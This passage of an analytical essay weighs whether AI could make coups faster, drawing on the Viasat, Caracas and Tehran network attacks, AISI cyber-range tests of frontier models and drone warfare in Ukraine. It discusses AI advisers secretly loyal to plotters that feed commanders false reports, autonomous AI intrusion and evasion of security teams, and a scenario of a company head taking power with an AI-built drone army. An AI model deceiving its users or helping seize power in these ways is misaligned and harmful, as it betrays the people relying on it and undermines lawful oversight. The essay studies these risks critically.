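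Accounts differ on how much the attack hurt the Ukrainian army. In March 2022, Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, described a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. Later that year he told the journalist Kim Zetter that the military effect had been much smaller, because the army relied mainly on landlines and kept the satellite link as a backup. His later account fits better with what followed. The government kept giving orders, and on the second evening of the war President Volodymyr Zelensky posted a phone video of himself and his closest officials in the streets of Kyiv.

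The Viasat attack is probably the best evidence that attackers can time a network attack to a chosen hour. Its effect on German wind turbines suggests that they had much less control over where the disruption spread. A state with large resources carried out the attack successfully, but it cut only one of the target government's several communication channels.

The blackout in Caracas on 3 January 2026, as American forces came to capture Maduro, is harder to interpret. President Donald Trump credited "a certain expertise we have", and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Space Command, Cyber Command and other agencies had layered their effects to open a path for the raid. Their remarks led to speculation that hackers had cut the power. Louise Marie Hurel's *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the evidence doesn't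 establish whether Cyber Command caused the blackout, contributed to it, or only did reconnaissance.

American forces had other ways to cut the city's power. Hurel names graphite bombs, which disable electrical grids, and treats cyber effects as only a possible addition. The grid was also failing before anyone attacked it. One dam, Guri, supplies roughly 70 to 80 percent of Venezuela's electricity, and in 2019 a blackout spread to at least 18 states. Maduro blamed an American cyberattack, but most experts blamed a fire that destroyed the transmission lines from Guri to the capital. Because the grid is so unreliable, it is difficult to tell whether an attack or a breakdown caused an outage.

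Hurel also argues that cyber operations would not explain the raid's success even if they had caused the whole blackout. The raid depended on disabling the air defences, and jamming or bombs could do that whether or not Caracas had power. A blackout is also a crude way to cut a government's communications, since military headquarters commonly have their own generators and radios.

The attack on communications in Tehran was much narrower. The Financial Times reported that before the strike on Khamenei on 28 February 2026, Israel disrupted parts of about a dozen mobile phone towers near his compound, so that phones there seemed busy when called. The aim was to stop a warning from reaching his guards. The account rests on unnamed sources, and it is uncertain whether the disruption blocked any warning.

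If the account is right, Tehran is the closest of the three cases to what premise 2 describes, because the attackers chose the place, the moment and a disguise. But they only had to keep one man's guards uninformed for the few minutes before missiles arrived, whereas plotters who want to govern would have to stop a whole state's defenders from coordinating for hours. Nothing public shows that AI caused the network disruption in any of the three cases, so they are evidence of what skilled states can do. AI matters to premise 2 if it lets a small group do as much or lets anyone do considerably more.

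### What AI models can break into

The most useful independent tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, often before release. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must attack without human help.

The first range that a model completed, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026 and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished. A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling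 Tower, which focuses on equipment that runs industrial plants.

Both ranges were small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder ones. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results on the hardest so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in, so a model has to find a weakness they didn't know about. Building and securing it took five months. Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, and their predecessor never did.

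| Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (April 2026) | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (May 2026) | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (May 2026) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (May 2026) | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
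| Zero Energy (December 2026) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. So the cost of computing would not stop any plotter who can get such a model without its safeguards.

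The time a break-in takes matters more. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives median run times of 15.4 and 42.6 hours for the two models. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours, which may describe its fastest run. The response windows in the previous section ran from about two and a half hours to a day, so a plotter who began breaking in when the troops moved would often finish after the contest was over. The plotter would have to break in days or weeks ahead and stay unnoticed until the access was needed.

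These times may soon be out of date because progress has been fast. AISI also measures the length of cyber task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80 percent of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The measure is less reliable for the longest tasks, because only six of its tasks last eight hours or more. AISI thinks its results understate what the models can do, and it calls the Zero Energy result "a floor, not a ceiling".

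### What the tests leave out

Zero Energy had no security team to watch for intruders or disconnect a machine that behaved strangely. In the earlier ranges, models were also not penalised for setting off alarms. Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and that they give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

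Real security teams vary widely in quality. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes an exercise in which the American cybersecurity agency's own testers attacked two organisations that run critical infrastructure. The testers gained broad control of both networks. One organisation's security team detected and contained the first intrusion, while the other's noticed nothing. A government's command network connects many organisations, and plotters can't easily know in advance which of them would detect and contain an intrusion.

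Evasion also seems to be the skill that is improving least. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate rose from 85 to 100 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51 to 52 percent on evasion. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could endanger real systems but didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. Plotters would have to stay hidden in many networks before the day of the coup, so the flat evasion score counts against the strong form of premise 2.

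A setup error also made the Zero Energy test easier by starting the models further inside the network than AISI had intended, though they still had no login credentials. AISI plans a new version with one starting position outside the network and one inside. Until then, the perfect scores are only weak evidence that models could get in from outside.

Military systems pose a different problem because they are less familiar to a model. AISI's ranges resemble ordinary company networks, whose software will appear many times in a model's training data. An army's command network may use equipment with no public documentation and radio links that aren't connected to the internet. Unfamiliarity is less of an obstacle than it was a year ago. AISI saw the two Astra models form and test their own hypotheses and do original security research, which it had not seen before, so they don't depend entirely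 on known techniques. But a model can experiment on a system only if it can reach the system or a copy of it, and few plotters outside the armed forces could arrange either.

A coup would also need many of these effects at the same moment, but AISI measures one network at a time. Suppose a plan requires ten separate networks to fail at the same hour, and each attack works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others. All ten would work only 35 percent of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, but a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would do the same about one time in twenty. With a 78 percent success rate, all ten attacks would work only 8 percent of the time.

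These figures are illustrative. The plotters' odds could be better if the networks share software, since one flaw may then open all of them, or if the plotters break in beforehand, since they can then retry after a failure. But each early intrusion could be discovered. If each of the ten security teams has a 5 percent chance of noticing, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent, and one team's warning may be enough to expose the plot, as one officer's was in Turkey.

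### Whether AI removes the old limits

Before AI could do much of the work of a cyberattack, many scholars doubted that such attacks would decide conflicts. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued in 2021 that hackers face a trade-off among speed, the intensity of the effect and control over it, so gaining more of one usually means losing some of the others. An attack on a power grid might take years of quiet preparation and then cause a short outage. On this view, cyber operations are too slow to prepare and too hard to time to be much use in a crisis.

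The argument for premise 2 is that AI changes the first part of this trade-off. A team of experts can study only a few targets at once, while an attacker with enough computing power could run a copy of a model against every target. According to the NCSC's annual report, as quoted in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, AI already makes attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute, and at greater scale". If preparation takes days, plotters can prepare more access than they need, accept that some of it will fail, and wait for a good political moment instead of building their timetable around the hacking.

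Hurel's RUSI commentary gives reasons to doubt that this would be enough. It argues that cyber effects are notoriously hard to scale and calibrate, and that bombs give more certainty to an attacker who is already using force. Calibration is hard in the case of the Venezuelan grid because poor maintenance makes a system easier to break into but also makes it impossible to predict how far a failure will spread. Making hacking easier doesn't solve that problem. Even a perfect AI analysis of a network's software might not reveal that an operator keeps an old radio in a cupboard.

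But her comparison with bombs fits a foreign raid better than a coup. Most plotters have no bombers, and those who do may not want to bomb their own capital. She also points out that using secret access tends to reveal it, so states hesitate to use it. Plotters who face execution if they fail have little reason to save it for later. She acknowledges that cyberattacks are good at creating confusion early in an operation, as when Russian hackers timed power cuts in Ukraine to coincide with missile strikes in 2022. For the strong claim to hold, causing confusion in the opening hours is most of what a network attack needs to do.

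For a coup, the more relevant comparison is between hacking and using people. Insiders have always been able to cut communications by sending soldiers to the telephone exchange or ordering a technician to turn something off. Hacking adds little to what they can physically shut down. It would mainly reduce the number of people who have to know about the plot, which is an advantage but falls far short of cutting off a whole state's communications.

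### Taking over automated forces

Forethought describes demanding conditions under which plotters could gain an army by hacking. The state's armed forces must already include many fully autonomous systems, and the attacker must have much stronger cyber abilities than everyone else, including the people defending those systems. The attacker must also hack many systems at once, disabling some and seizing others, before the humans in charge can disconnect them. The attacker would not need all of them, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could stop other units from intervening.

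The middle condition is the most doubtful for a group outside the leading AI companies. Defenders with models as good as the attacker's can search for the same flaws first and repair them. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by 6 to 10 months in 2025, and by less in later evaluations covering progress up to February 2026. AISI cautions that this may not hold for later jumps such as Mythos Preview. A lead of a few months could still be decisive if the armed forces repair their systems slowly, but it would belong to whoever controls the newest model. In practice, that is a company's leadership or a government with power over it, and they have other routes to a coup.

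The route becomes possible only after armies have automated heavily, so in 2026 it does not support premise 2 as a claim about existing AI.

### Forged orders and false advice

To forge military orders, an attacker would usually have to defeat the cryptography that verifies who sent a message. In December 2026, AI advances put some of that protection in question. LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'* reports a warning from the US National Security Agency that recent discoveries by AI firms pose "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Anthropic, OpenAI and Cloudflare jointly urged organisations to move quickly to encryption that can also withstand quantum computers. According to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, about 70 percent of internet traffic in Britain already uses such encryption, and the hard part is upgrading the internal networks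 of very large, complex organisations. It aims for the move to be finished by January 2031.

The officials' warning suggests that forgery could become easier during the next few years, above all in big organisations with old internal networks, and armies are among the biggest. But the officials did not demonstrate a forgery or describe anyone faking a military order. Even if forgery becomes easier, an officer who receives a very unusual order to leave his barracks will probably call somebody to ask about it, which could expose the forgery.

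False advice could get around this problem because it might come from a source the officer already consults. Forethought notes that AI systems with secret loyalties could outmanoeuvre the plotters' opponents by giving them misleading technical and strategic advice. The most useful lie would be that the coup has already won, which Singh thinks plotters have always claimed. An AI adviser that summarised the situation for every headquarters could tell all of them that the other garrisons had joined the coup. Each commander would then have a reason to join or stand aside, which might make the report true.

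For this to work, most commanders would have to use the same adviser, or advisers built on the same model, and trust it on questions of loyalty as well as logistics. The plotters would have to compromise it undetected, by hacking it or by planting a hidden loyalty during development. The commanders would also have to lack a quick way to check what it told them, which seems the hardest condition to meet. Orbach's objection about Turkey, that nobody can monopolise information in a country with many channels, applies here too. A colonel whose adviser reports that the First Army has joined the coup can turn on a television and see that army's commander condemning it.

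False advice would work better by shifting an officer's judgment slightly than by deceiving him completely. In the earlier example, an officer who waits until he puts the coup's chances at 80 percent might join after a report raises his estimate from 70 to 85. The adviser could also mislead him by giving low priority to news of resistance. Both would be hard to detect on the night of the coup, which makes false advice more troubling than the conditions it requires suggest. It is also the only effect on networks discussed here that directly helps plotters win over uncommitted forces.

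### Why a general blackout also hurts the plotters

Plotters who cut all communications can't broadcast their own announcement to the officers who are deciding what to do. On Singh's theory, that announcement has to be public, because an officer gains confidence from knowing that the others have heard it too. In a blackout, each garrison would have to guess what the rest were doing, and for most officers in most countries the safest guess is that the government is still in charge.

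The mutineers in Niamey in 2026 reportedly held the state broadcaster, yet nobody knew their demands even after the fighting. In Turkey, the plotters coordinated partly through a WhatsApp group, so a general shutdown of mobile internet might have blocked both Erdoğan's video call and their own messages. Plotters could still use military radios, but so could loyal units on the same frequencies.

How serious the dilemma is depends on who benefits if nobody moves. It is worst for outsiders, such as junior officers, who need others to act on their behalf. It matters less to a palace guard that already holds the president, as in Niger in 2023, and least to a head of government attempting a self-coup, from whom soldiers already expect orders. Yoon made his announcement on live television before anyone could respond, so a blackout half an hour later would mostly have silenced his opponents. Soldiers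 would still have had to decide whether to drag lawmakers out of the chamber, but fewer lawmakers might have been there.

A selective attack would avoid the dilemma by cutting the government's channels while leaving the plotters' open. The Tehran case suggests that this is possible around one compound. To do it across a country, attackers would have to know which channels each loyal commander might use, including private phones, foreign broadcasters and satellite links that no domestic company controls. AI might help identify those channels, but no test so far has measured whether it can.

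A general blackout would also hinder both Forethought routes. An AI adviser can't mislead a headquarters that has lost its connection to it, unless a copy of the adviser runs on site. Hacked robots may need a working link to receive new orders, unless the attacker planted the orders beforehand. The plotters who would gain most from AI therefore need the state's networks to keep running, which lets the president use them too.

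## Finding, detaining and killing leaders

A president who has lost every government network can still walk into a television studio, so the opposing claim also needs its third premise, that AI can find a state's leaders and detain or kill them within minutes. Attackers have to know where a leader will be when the attack arrives, reach the leader despite distance, walls and guards, and then either kill the leader or capture and hold them.

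By December 2026, AI had helped most with locating people. Spies, pilots and commandos did nearly everything else in the capture of Maduro and the strike on Khamenei. In Ukraine, machines, usually steered by a person, reach and kill soldiers every day.

### The capture of Maduro

American forces took Maduro from his compound in Caracas in under three hours on 3 January 2026, after about five months of preparation. According to The Boston Globe's *Inside 'Operation Absolute Resolve,' the US effort to capture Maduro*, first published in The New York Times, the CIA had a team in Venezuela from August. Stealth drones gathered intelligence, and a source who could get close to Maduro monitored his movements. General Caine said this intelligence work had shown how Maduro moved, what he ate and what pets he kept. Commandos rehearsed the raid on a model of his safe house, and the United States moved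 more than 15,000 military personnel into the region.

On the night, about 150 aircraft took off from 20 bases and ships. Some destroyed air defences to open a corridor for the helicopters. CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe*, an analysis from an American think tank, puts the number of special operators at more than 200. The helicopters came under fire as they approached the compound at 2:01 a.m., and one was hit. Trump said that Maduro ran to the door of a steel-reinforced room but couldn't close it. By 4:29 a.m. Maduro was on an American warship. The raid killed about 75 people, including 32 Cuban special forces soldiers who served as his bodyguards. About half a dozen American soldiers were injured, and none died.

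The commandos needed a great deal of support because special operators are light infantry, whom a determined mechanised force could easily overrun, according to CSIS. The Americans therefore also destroyed a vehicle site at the military complex where Maduro was staying. The poor condition of Venezuela's armed forces, which CSIS blames on neglect, corruption and low morale, made the operation easier. Crews had left air defence batteries out in the open. Electronic warfare, and possibly hacking, had also disrupted Venezuelan command networks.

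It isn't clear what AI contributed to the Maduro raid. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites sources who said the military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, both before and during the raid, but Axios couldn't confirm the model's role. The Indian Express' *AI in warfare* (2026) notes that Reuters could not verify a similar report in The Wall Street Journal. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled on a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that grew partly out of the episode. *AI Technology Played a Key Role in U.S. Capture of Nicolás Maduro* (Martinez, 2026) reports that the ruling mentions Claude's use in a "sensitive overseas military operation" without naming the operation. The court documents list tasks for Claude that include processing classified documents, summarising threat assessments and translating intercepted material.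 Those tasks could help people find a target and plan a raid, but they have little to do with reaching or seizing the target.

Anthropic's terms support the same conclusion. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), they let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare, which Anthropic believed Claude could not yet carry out reliably. The terms are weak evidence of what the military did, because Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. For the same reason, contract terms alone would not stop an official who wanted to use such a model in a coup.

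*Operation Absolute Resolve* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Josh Luberisse's analysis of the raid, in which preparation took roughly 1,200 times as long as the operation. The figure is just five months divided by three hours, but it shows that a plotter would have to save time on preparation. Using AI to shorten the raid by an hour would barely change the total time, whereas using it to cut five months of watching to a week would let many more people attempt something similar.

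### The strike on Khamenei

The attack on Khamenei was quicker on the day but probably took more preparation. Williams (2026), in *'Thought they'd never be caught'*, a report for the news agency AFP, says the first missiles hit the leadership compound in central Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. on 28 February, two hours and five minutes after the Israeli jets took off. Khamenei was due to meet senior officials there that morning. The strike also killed the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, the defence minister and at least a dozen other senior figures.

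Because the jets needed two hours to get there, the attackers had to predict where Khamenei would be when the missiles landed, and a scheduled meeting let them do so. Accounts differ about who learned of the meeting. The New York Times credited the CIA, which had tracked Khamenei for months. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*, Israeli officials say they had monitored his meetings with his closest advisers for much of the previous year, and had learned that the meeting on 28 February had moved from the evening to the morning. Both accounts could be true, and both services have an interest in claiming credit.

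According to the Israeli officials, Khamenei was with family members in his residence when the strike killed him. His son Mojtaba was also at the compound but survived, partly because he had stepped into the garden, and became supreme leader a week later.

### What the AI platform did

The best evidence that AI helps locate leaders comes from the same Israeli officials, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Israel had hacked street cameras, payment systems and the central hubs that route Iran's communications, and had recruited regime insiders. Its hackers also found databases of the sites where leaders were supposed to go in an emergency. A new, classified AI platform then searched all this material for clues to where leaders were and how they behaved. Raz Zimmt, an Iran specialist who once served in Israel's signals intelligence unit, said AI let Israel use data that had always been available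 but impossible to process.

The officials spoke anonymously and had an interest in making Iranians feel watched. They did not say how many leaders the platform found that human analysts would have missed. Still, their account is plausible in saying that people and hacking tools collected the data over several years and AI made it possible to search. A plotter with an equally good AI model but no access to cameras, phones or informants would have very little to search.

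An insider might already have that access. A state that watches its population closely has built much of what someone would need to find its own officials. Iran built central communications hubs so that it could cut off citizens' internet access, but the hubs also carried the messages of its leaders' guards and advisers, which made them an obvious place for Israel to listen. A head of government attempting a self-coup wouldn't have to hack such a system.

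AI has also tracked people in much larger numbers. In 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that another system alerted officers when a marked man entered his home. His sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The army denied that it used AI to decide who was a militant. If Abraham's account is accurate, software can already watch for thousands of people at once where surveillance is that extensive. The case is a limited guide to a coup, because the people tracked went home to sleep in a small territory under constant observation, and an army can carry on after missing one of them, while plotters may get only one chance to catch the defence minister.

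### The month after the first strike

By Israel's count, its forces killed more than 250 other senior Iranian officials in roughly the first month of the war. This may be the most intensive campaign against a state's leadership on record, and it suggests that such a campaign takes weeks. The opening strike killed Khamenei and more than a dozen senior figures at once because they were in one place. If Israel's count is right, the rest died at an average of about nine a day, even with Israeli drones and jets flying over Iran almost unopposed.

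Israel also missed in early March, when it destroyed a building in Qom where members of the body that chooses the supreme leader were expected to gather. The members met online instead, and all of them survived. An Israeli official later said that the aim had been to stop the meeting rather than to kill them.

Israeli officials attributed some of their success to their targets' mistakes. Although talks had broken down and the United States had finished its largest military build-up in the region in two decades, Khamenei and his lieutenants gathered above ground instead of in the tunnels and bunkers beneath his compound. "Nobody can explain it," one official said. Iran had restricted phone use by its leaders' guards, but the guards checked their phones as soon as their shifts ended.

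Khamenei's survival of the 12-day war of June 2025 doesn't clearly show that precautions keep a leader safe. Williams reports that he went into a bunker during the war, but Israel had considered striking him beforehand and set the idea aside to concentrate on Iran's nuclear programme. The targets' mistakes also matter less for a coup than for a war. Iran's leaders had months of warning that a strike might come, whereas the leaders of a country at peace have no reason to sleep in a bunker, and many of them publish their schedules. Plotters who kept their secret could count on their targets behaving as carelessly as Khamenei did.

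The US military also used AI. Fox News reports that it confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and said humans made the final decisions. There is no public evidence that an AI system chose to attack an Iranian leader without a person's approval. So someone still had to approve each killing, and in a coup that person could refuse.

### How autonomous the machines in Ukraine are

Ukraine is the best place to see what machines can do without soldiers beside them. President Zelensky said its ground robots, many of which carry supplies or evacuate the wounded, completed 22,000 missions in three months, according to Euromaidan Press' *No infantry* (2026). In April 2026, he also announced that Ukrainian forces had taken a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. DroneXL (2026) reported that nobody could verify this independently, and 404 Media found it unclear which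 mission he meant.

Better documented cases show people in control at nearly every step. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) describes a robot with a machine gun that held an intersection against Russian attacks for 45 days in summer 2025. The robot let soldiers stay away from the intersection, but it didn't fight on its own. Drones spotted the attackers and relayed what they saw to a remote operator.

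Reports of the robot that captured three Russian soldiers in January 2026 disagree about its autonomy. Euromaidan Press' *For first time in history, Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian* calls it an autonomous combat machine, while the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a remotely piloted vehicle. Futurism's *Sir Render* says the robot uses AI to identify targets. These descriptions can be reconciled if software identifies possible targets while a person drives and decides when to shoot. Such a machine isn't an autonomous weapon, because a human still has to act after switching it on.

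Small attack drones have moved further towards autonomy. On some, a pilot marks a target and software steers the last stretch. The main reason is jamming, since most small drones depend on a radio link and often miss if they lose it a few hundred metres from the target. Kateryna Bondar, who studies the war at CSIS, estimated in 2025 that automated navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Other drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, which keeps the pilot in control but limits the range.

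These improvements help drones reach a target that someone has already found. A tank in a field is also much easier for software to recognise than one person leaving a building among bodyguards. Both armies have learned to hang nets over roads and fit cages to vehicles, which work against drones whether or not they are controlled by radio. Walls protect people even better, because a small drone carries only a small explosive charge.

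Attempts to use small drones against heads of government have mostly failed:

- In Caracas in August 2018, two drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade where Maduro was speaking. He was unhurt. His government said that jamming had thrown one drone off course, while the other struck an apartment building.
- In Baghdad in November 2021, three drones attacked the residence of the Iraqi prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi. Guards shot down two. The third hit the building and wounded several guards, but he escaped serious harm.
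- In October 2024, a drone from Lebanon hit Benjamin Netanyahu's private home in Caesarea while he was elsewhere.

The three attacks failed at different points. In Caracas the drones didn't reach the target, in Baghdad the protection held, and in Caesarea the target wasn't there. More autonomy might have prevented the first failure and possibly the second. An attacker with 100 drones might also have overwhelmed the guards in Baghdad, and three cases are too few to give a reliable failure rate. Israel's strikes through apartment windows show that drones can kill people indoors, but Israel controlled the sky and knew who was behind each window.

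### Why detention is harder to automate than killing

Capturing a leader takes more work than killing one. An attack drone is finished once it hits its target, but captors have to confirm the person's identity, overcome guards without harming the prisoner, search and move the prisoner, hold off any rescue, and keep the prisoner until he or she no longer matters. To capture Maduro, the Americans needed commandos to enter the building, helicopters to come back for him, FBI agents to arrest him, and strikes on nearby forces that might have intervened. Killing him would have needed the same intelligence but perhaps only a few missiles.

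Surrenders to robots in Ukraine are the closest thing to automated detention. In July 2025, Ukrainian drones and ground robots attacked a fortified Russian position in the Kharkiv region. According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), a robot broadcast a message telling the soldiers to surrender or die, and 17 came out with their hands up. A drone led them to Ukrainian soldiers, who took them prisoner. In the brigade's account, quoted in Defense One (2026), the survivors gave up as another robot approached their destroyed dugout. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* adds that Ukrainian infantry entered the position only after the surrender. In January 2026, three men surrendered to a single robot, taking off their gear and lying down beside it. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has claimed more than 100 surrenders over that winter.

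These accounts come mostly from the Ukrainian military, its government and a robot manufacturer, all of which benefit from them. Even if they are accurate, they describe prisoners who cooperated. The soldiers disarmed themselves and walked where the drone led them, and people took over when they arrived. Russian soldiers cut off in a ruined trench had good reason to cooperate, because they believed they would otherwise die.

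Plotters who want a leader alive, perhaps to sign a resignation or to keep loyal troops from attacking, can't easily threaten to kill that leader, who might not believe them. If the leader locks a door and waits for help, a small drone can guard the corridor or explode, but it can't carry anyone out. Militaries don't have humanoid robots that can force the door and restrain someone safely. For now, an automated attack on leaders would mostly be an attempt to kill them.

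Killing a leader has drawbacks for plotters. It can remove a reason for the army not to resist. In Niger in 2023, the army stood aside partly to protect the president, who was still alive. A death can also be hard to prove quickly. On 28 February, Iranian officials first insisted that Khamenei had survived, and state television announced his death only the next morning. A few hours of doubt about whether a leader is dead can decide a coup, as in Berlin in July 1944, when Goebbels could announce that Hitler was alive. Plotters who capture a leader can show the prisoner on camera at once. Killing may also turn a leader into a martyr, which is how the Iranian state now presents Khamenei.

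### Many people at one moment

Killing or detaining one leader is rarely enough, because several people can rally resistance from different places, as the Turkish plotters found in 2016.

In a hypothetical plot to remove 20 people, the plotters have a 90 percent chance of knowing where each person is, and an attack on the right place succeeds 90 percent of the time. Each person then has a 19 percent chance of escaping. On average nearly four would get away, and the chance of catching all 20 would be below 2 percent. The plot might still succeed, depending on who escaped, but the plotters couldn't choose who that would be, and the survivors would know what was happening.

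Locations also go out of date. Someone in a car can be ten kilometres from the last confirmed sighting within 20 minutes. A list of where officials live or usually have lunch is useful for planning, but people attacking many officials at once need to know where each one is at that moment. AI could plausibly help a great deal with this, because matching many streams of data against many names is tedious for people and easy for software to do in parallel. It can't make up for missing data, for example when an official has left their phone at home or gone to see a friend.

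A meeting solves much of the problem of finding leaders by bringing them to one place, which is why the opening strike on Tehran killed so many at once. But attackers must then strike on the targets' schedule, and if the meeting moves, as it did in Qom, they can miss everyone.

South Korea in 2024 would have been harder still, because the decisive group was a parliament. To prevent the vote, plotters would have had to keep away at least 40 of the 190 lawmakers who took part. Finding 40 people across Seoul late at night is much harder than locking one building, and Yoon's troops concentrated on the building.

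### A company head with an army of tiny drones

Forethought describes a scenario that combines all three tasks. A company's AI systems automate AI research, then other cognitive work, then physical work, until they have replaced all the company's employees. The company raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the company's head orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones to "neutralise" key military and government officials. He then declares himself acting head of state while thousands of drones patrol the capital.

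| Step | Closest precedent | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over the company's research and all its other work | Partial automation of programming and office work | Robots that can replace every factory worker |
| The company builds a huge industrial base | Large private manufacturers | Factories without staff or suppliers who might talk |
| Robots make an army of tiny drones | Ukraine's yearly output of millions of small drones | Production without people, finished before the state notices |
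| Drones neutralise key officials | Single strikes on leaders, and drones launched from hiding | Live locations for many officials, and any way to detain them |
| Drones patrol the capital | Remotely piloted drones over front lines | Automated forces that can control a city |

The drones are the least speculative part. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones smuggled into the country in lorries. The operation shows that an attacker can bring many drones close to well-guarded sites without being noticed, and so avoid most air defences. But it took a national intelligence service about 18 months, people piloted the drones, and the targets were parked aircraft, whereas a leader may move unexpectedly.

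The earlier steps are less plausible. Forethought acknowledges that building a significant military force today is slow and visible, and that a state would notice a private army and shut it down long before it became a threat. The scenario avoids this by replacing the human workers who might report the army. That requires robots able to do any factory job, along with the supply chain behind them, and no company had anything close to this by December 2026. Forethought says its whole analysis concerns AI far more capable than today's.

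The scenario also has a timing problem. Governments usually take months or years to break up a company, and the attempt would draw attention to its factories. The officials involved would probably not expect an armed attack, so they might not look for drones, but they would have had years to wonder why one company owned so many robots. Most of the warning would therefore come before the first strike, and whether anyone had acted on it would matter more than having only a few minutes to respond afterwards.

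"Neutralise" could also mean either killing or detaining, and the choice matters. Tiny drones can kill people but not detain them. A company head who killed a government's senior officials would begin his rule with no legal standing, and the army would have strong reasons to fight him. The scenario addresses this with thousands of drones that patrol the capital and put down opposition. Forethought thinks this kind of automated force could replace soldiers, and it helps the company head more than the killings do.

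Forethought mentions another version in which a head of state or senior officer abuses the procurement system to build a personal guard. This needs less new technology, because the plotter can use the state's factories and budget and present the force as legitimate until the coup. It would also leave procurement records that auditors and legislators can inspect, at least where they are still allowed to.

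### Whether a plotter at home would need less

A domestic plotter would need much less force to reach the leaders. Most of the aircraft over Venezuela were there to get the commandos in and out, and a group already in the capital doesn't have to cross hostile airspace. It could also act on fresher information, because the journey takes minutes rather than two hours. Some plotters wouldn't need to search for the leaders. In Niger, the president's guards already knew where he was. In Turkey, officers on his own staff helped to seize the chief of the general staff. In 1979, a few days after becoming president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein called senior party members to a meeting, had the names of supposed traitors read out, and watched guards lead them from the hall.

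In other ways, a domestic plotter has the harder job. The United States wanted one man and took him out of the country, so it did not need to stop Venezuelan politicians from speaking on television the next morning. Someone who intends to govern has to deal with everyone who could rally opposition, and then stay within reach of those who escaped. A domestic plotter also has to hide preparations from the state's own security services. The plot could collapse if one member talked, while the CIA could keep a team in Caracas for five months at little risk to the US government.

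Outsiders, such as the head of a company, have the least access to information about leaders' movements, but they could still learn something. In 2024, Le Monde found that bodyguards of the French, American and Russian presidents had revealed their own locations through a fitness app. Such data can show where a leader has been or plans to stay, but it seldom shows where 20 officials are at a given minute. To learn that, an outsider would probably have to hack the state's systems or recruit someone with access to them, which brings back the risk of exposure that AI was supposed to reduce.

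For an insider, AI may support premise 3 mainly by reducing the number of people who have to agree to help. On the night of martial law in South Korea, the head of the military's counterintelligence command asked for help in locating more than a dozen people, including the leaders of both main parties. Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the national intelligence agency, testified that he wrote down some of the names, decided the request was madness and did not act on it. The chief of police said he ignored a similar request. Yoon's commanders depended on these two officials to use the state's tracking powers. An AI system that searched the same records for anyone with the right password would have carried out the request, unless its designers had built it to refuse.

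## Why removing leaders does not by itself transfer power

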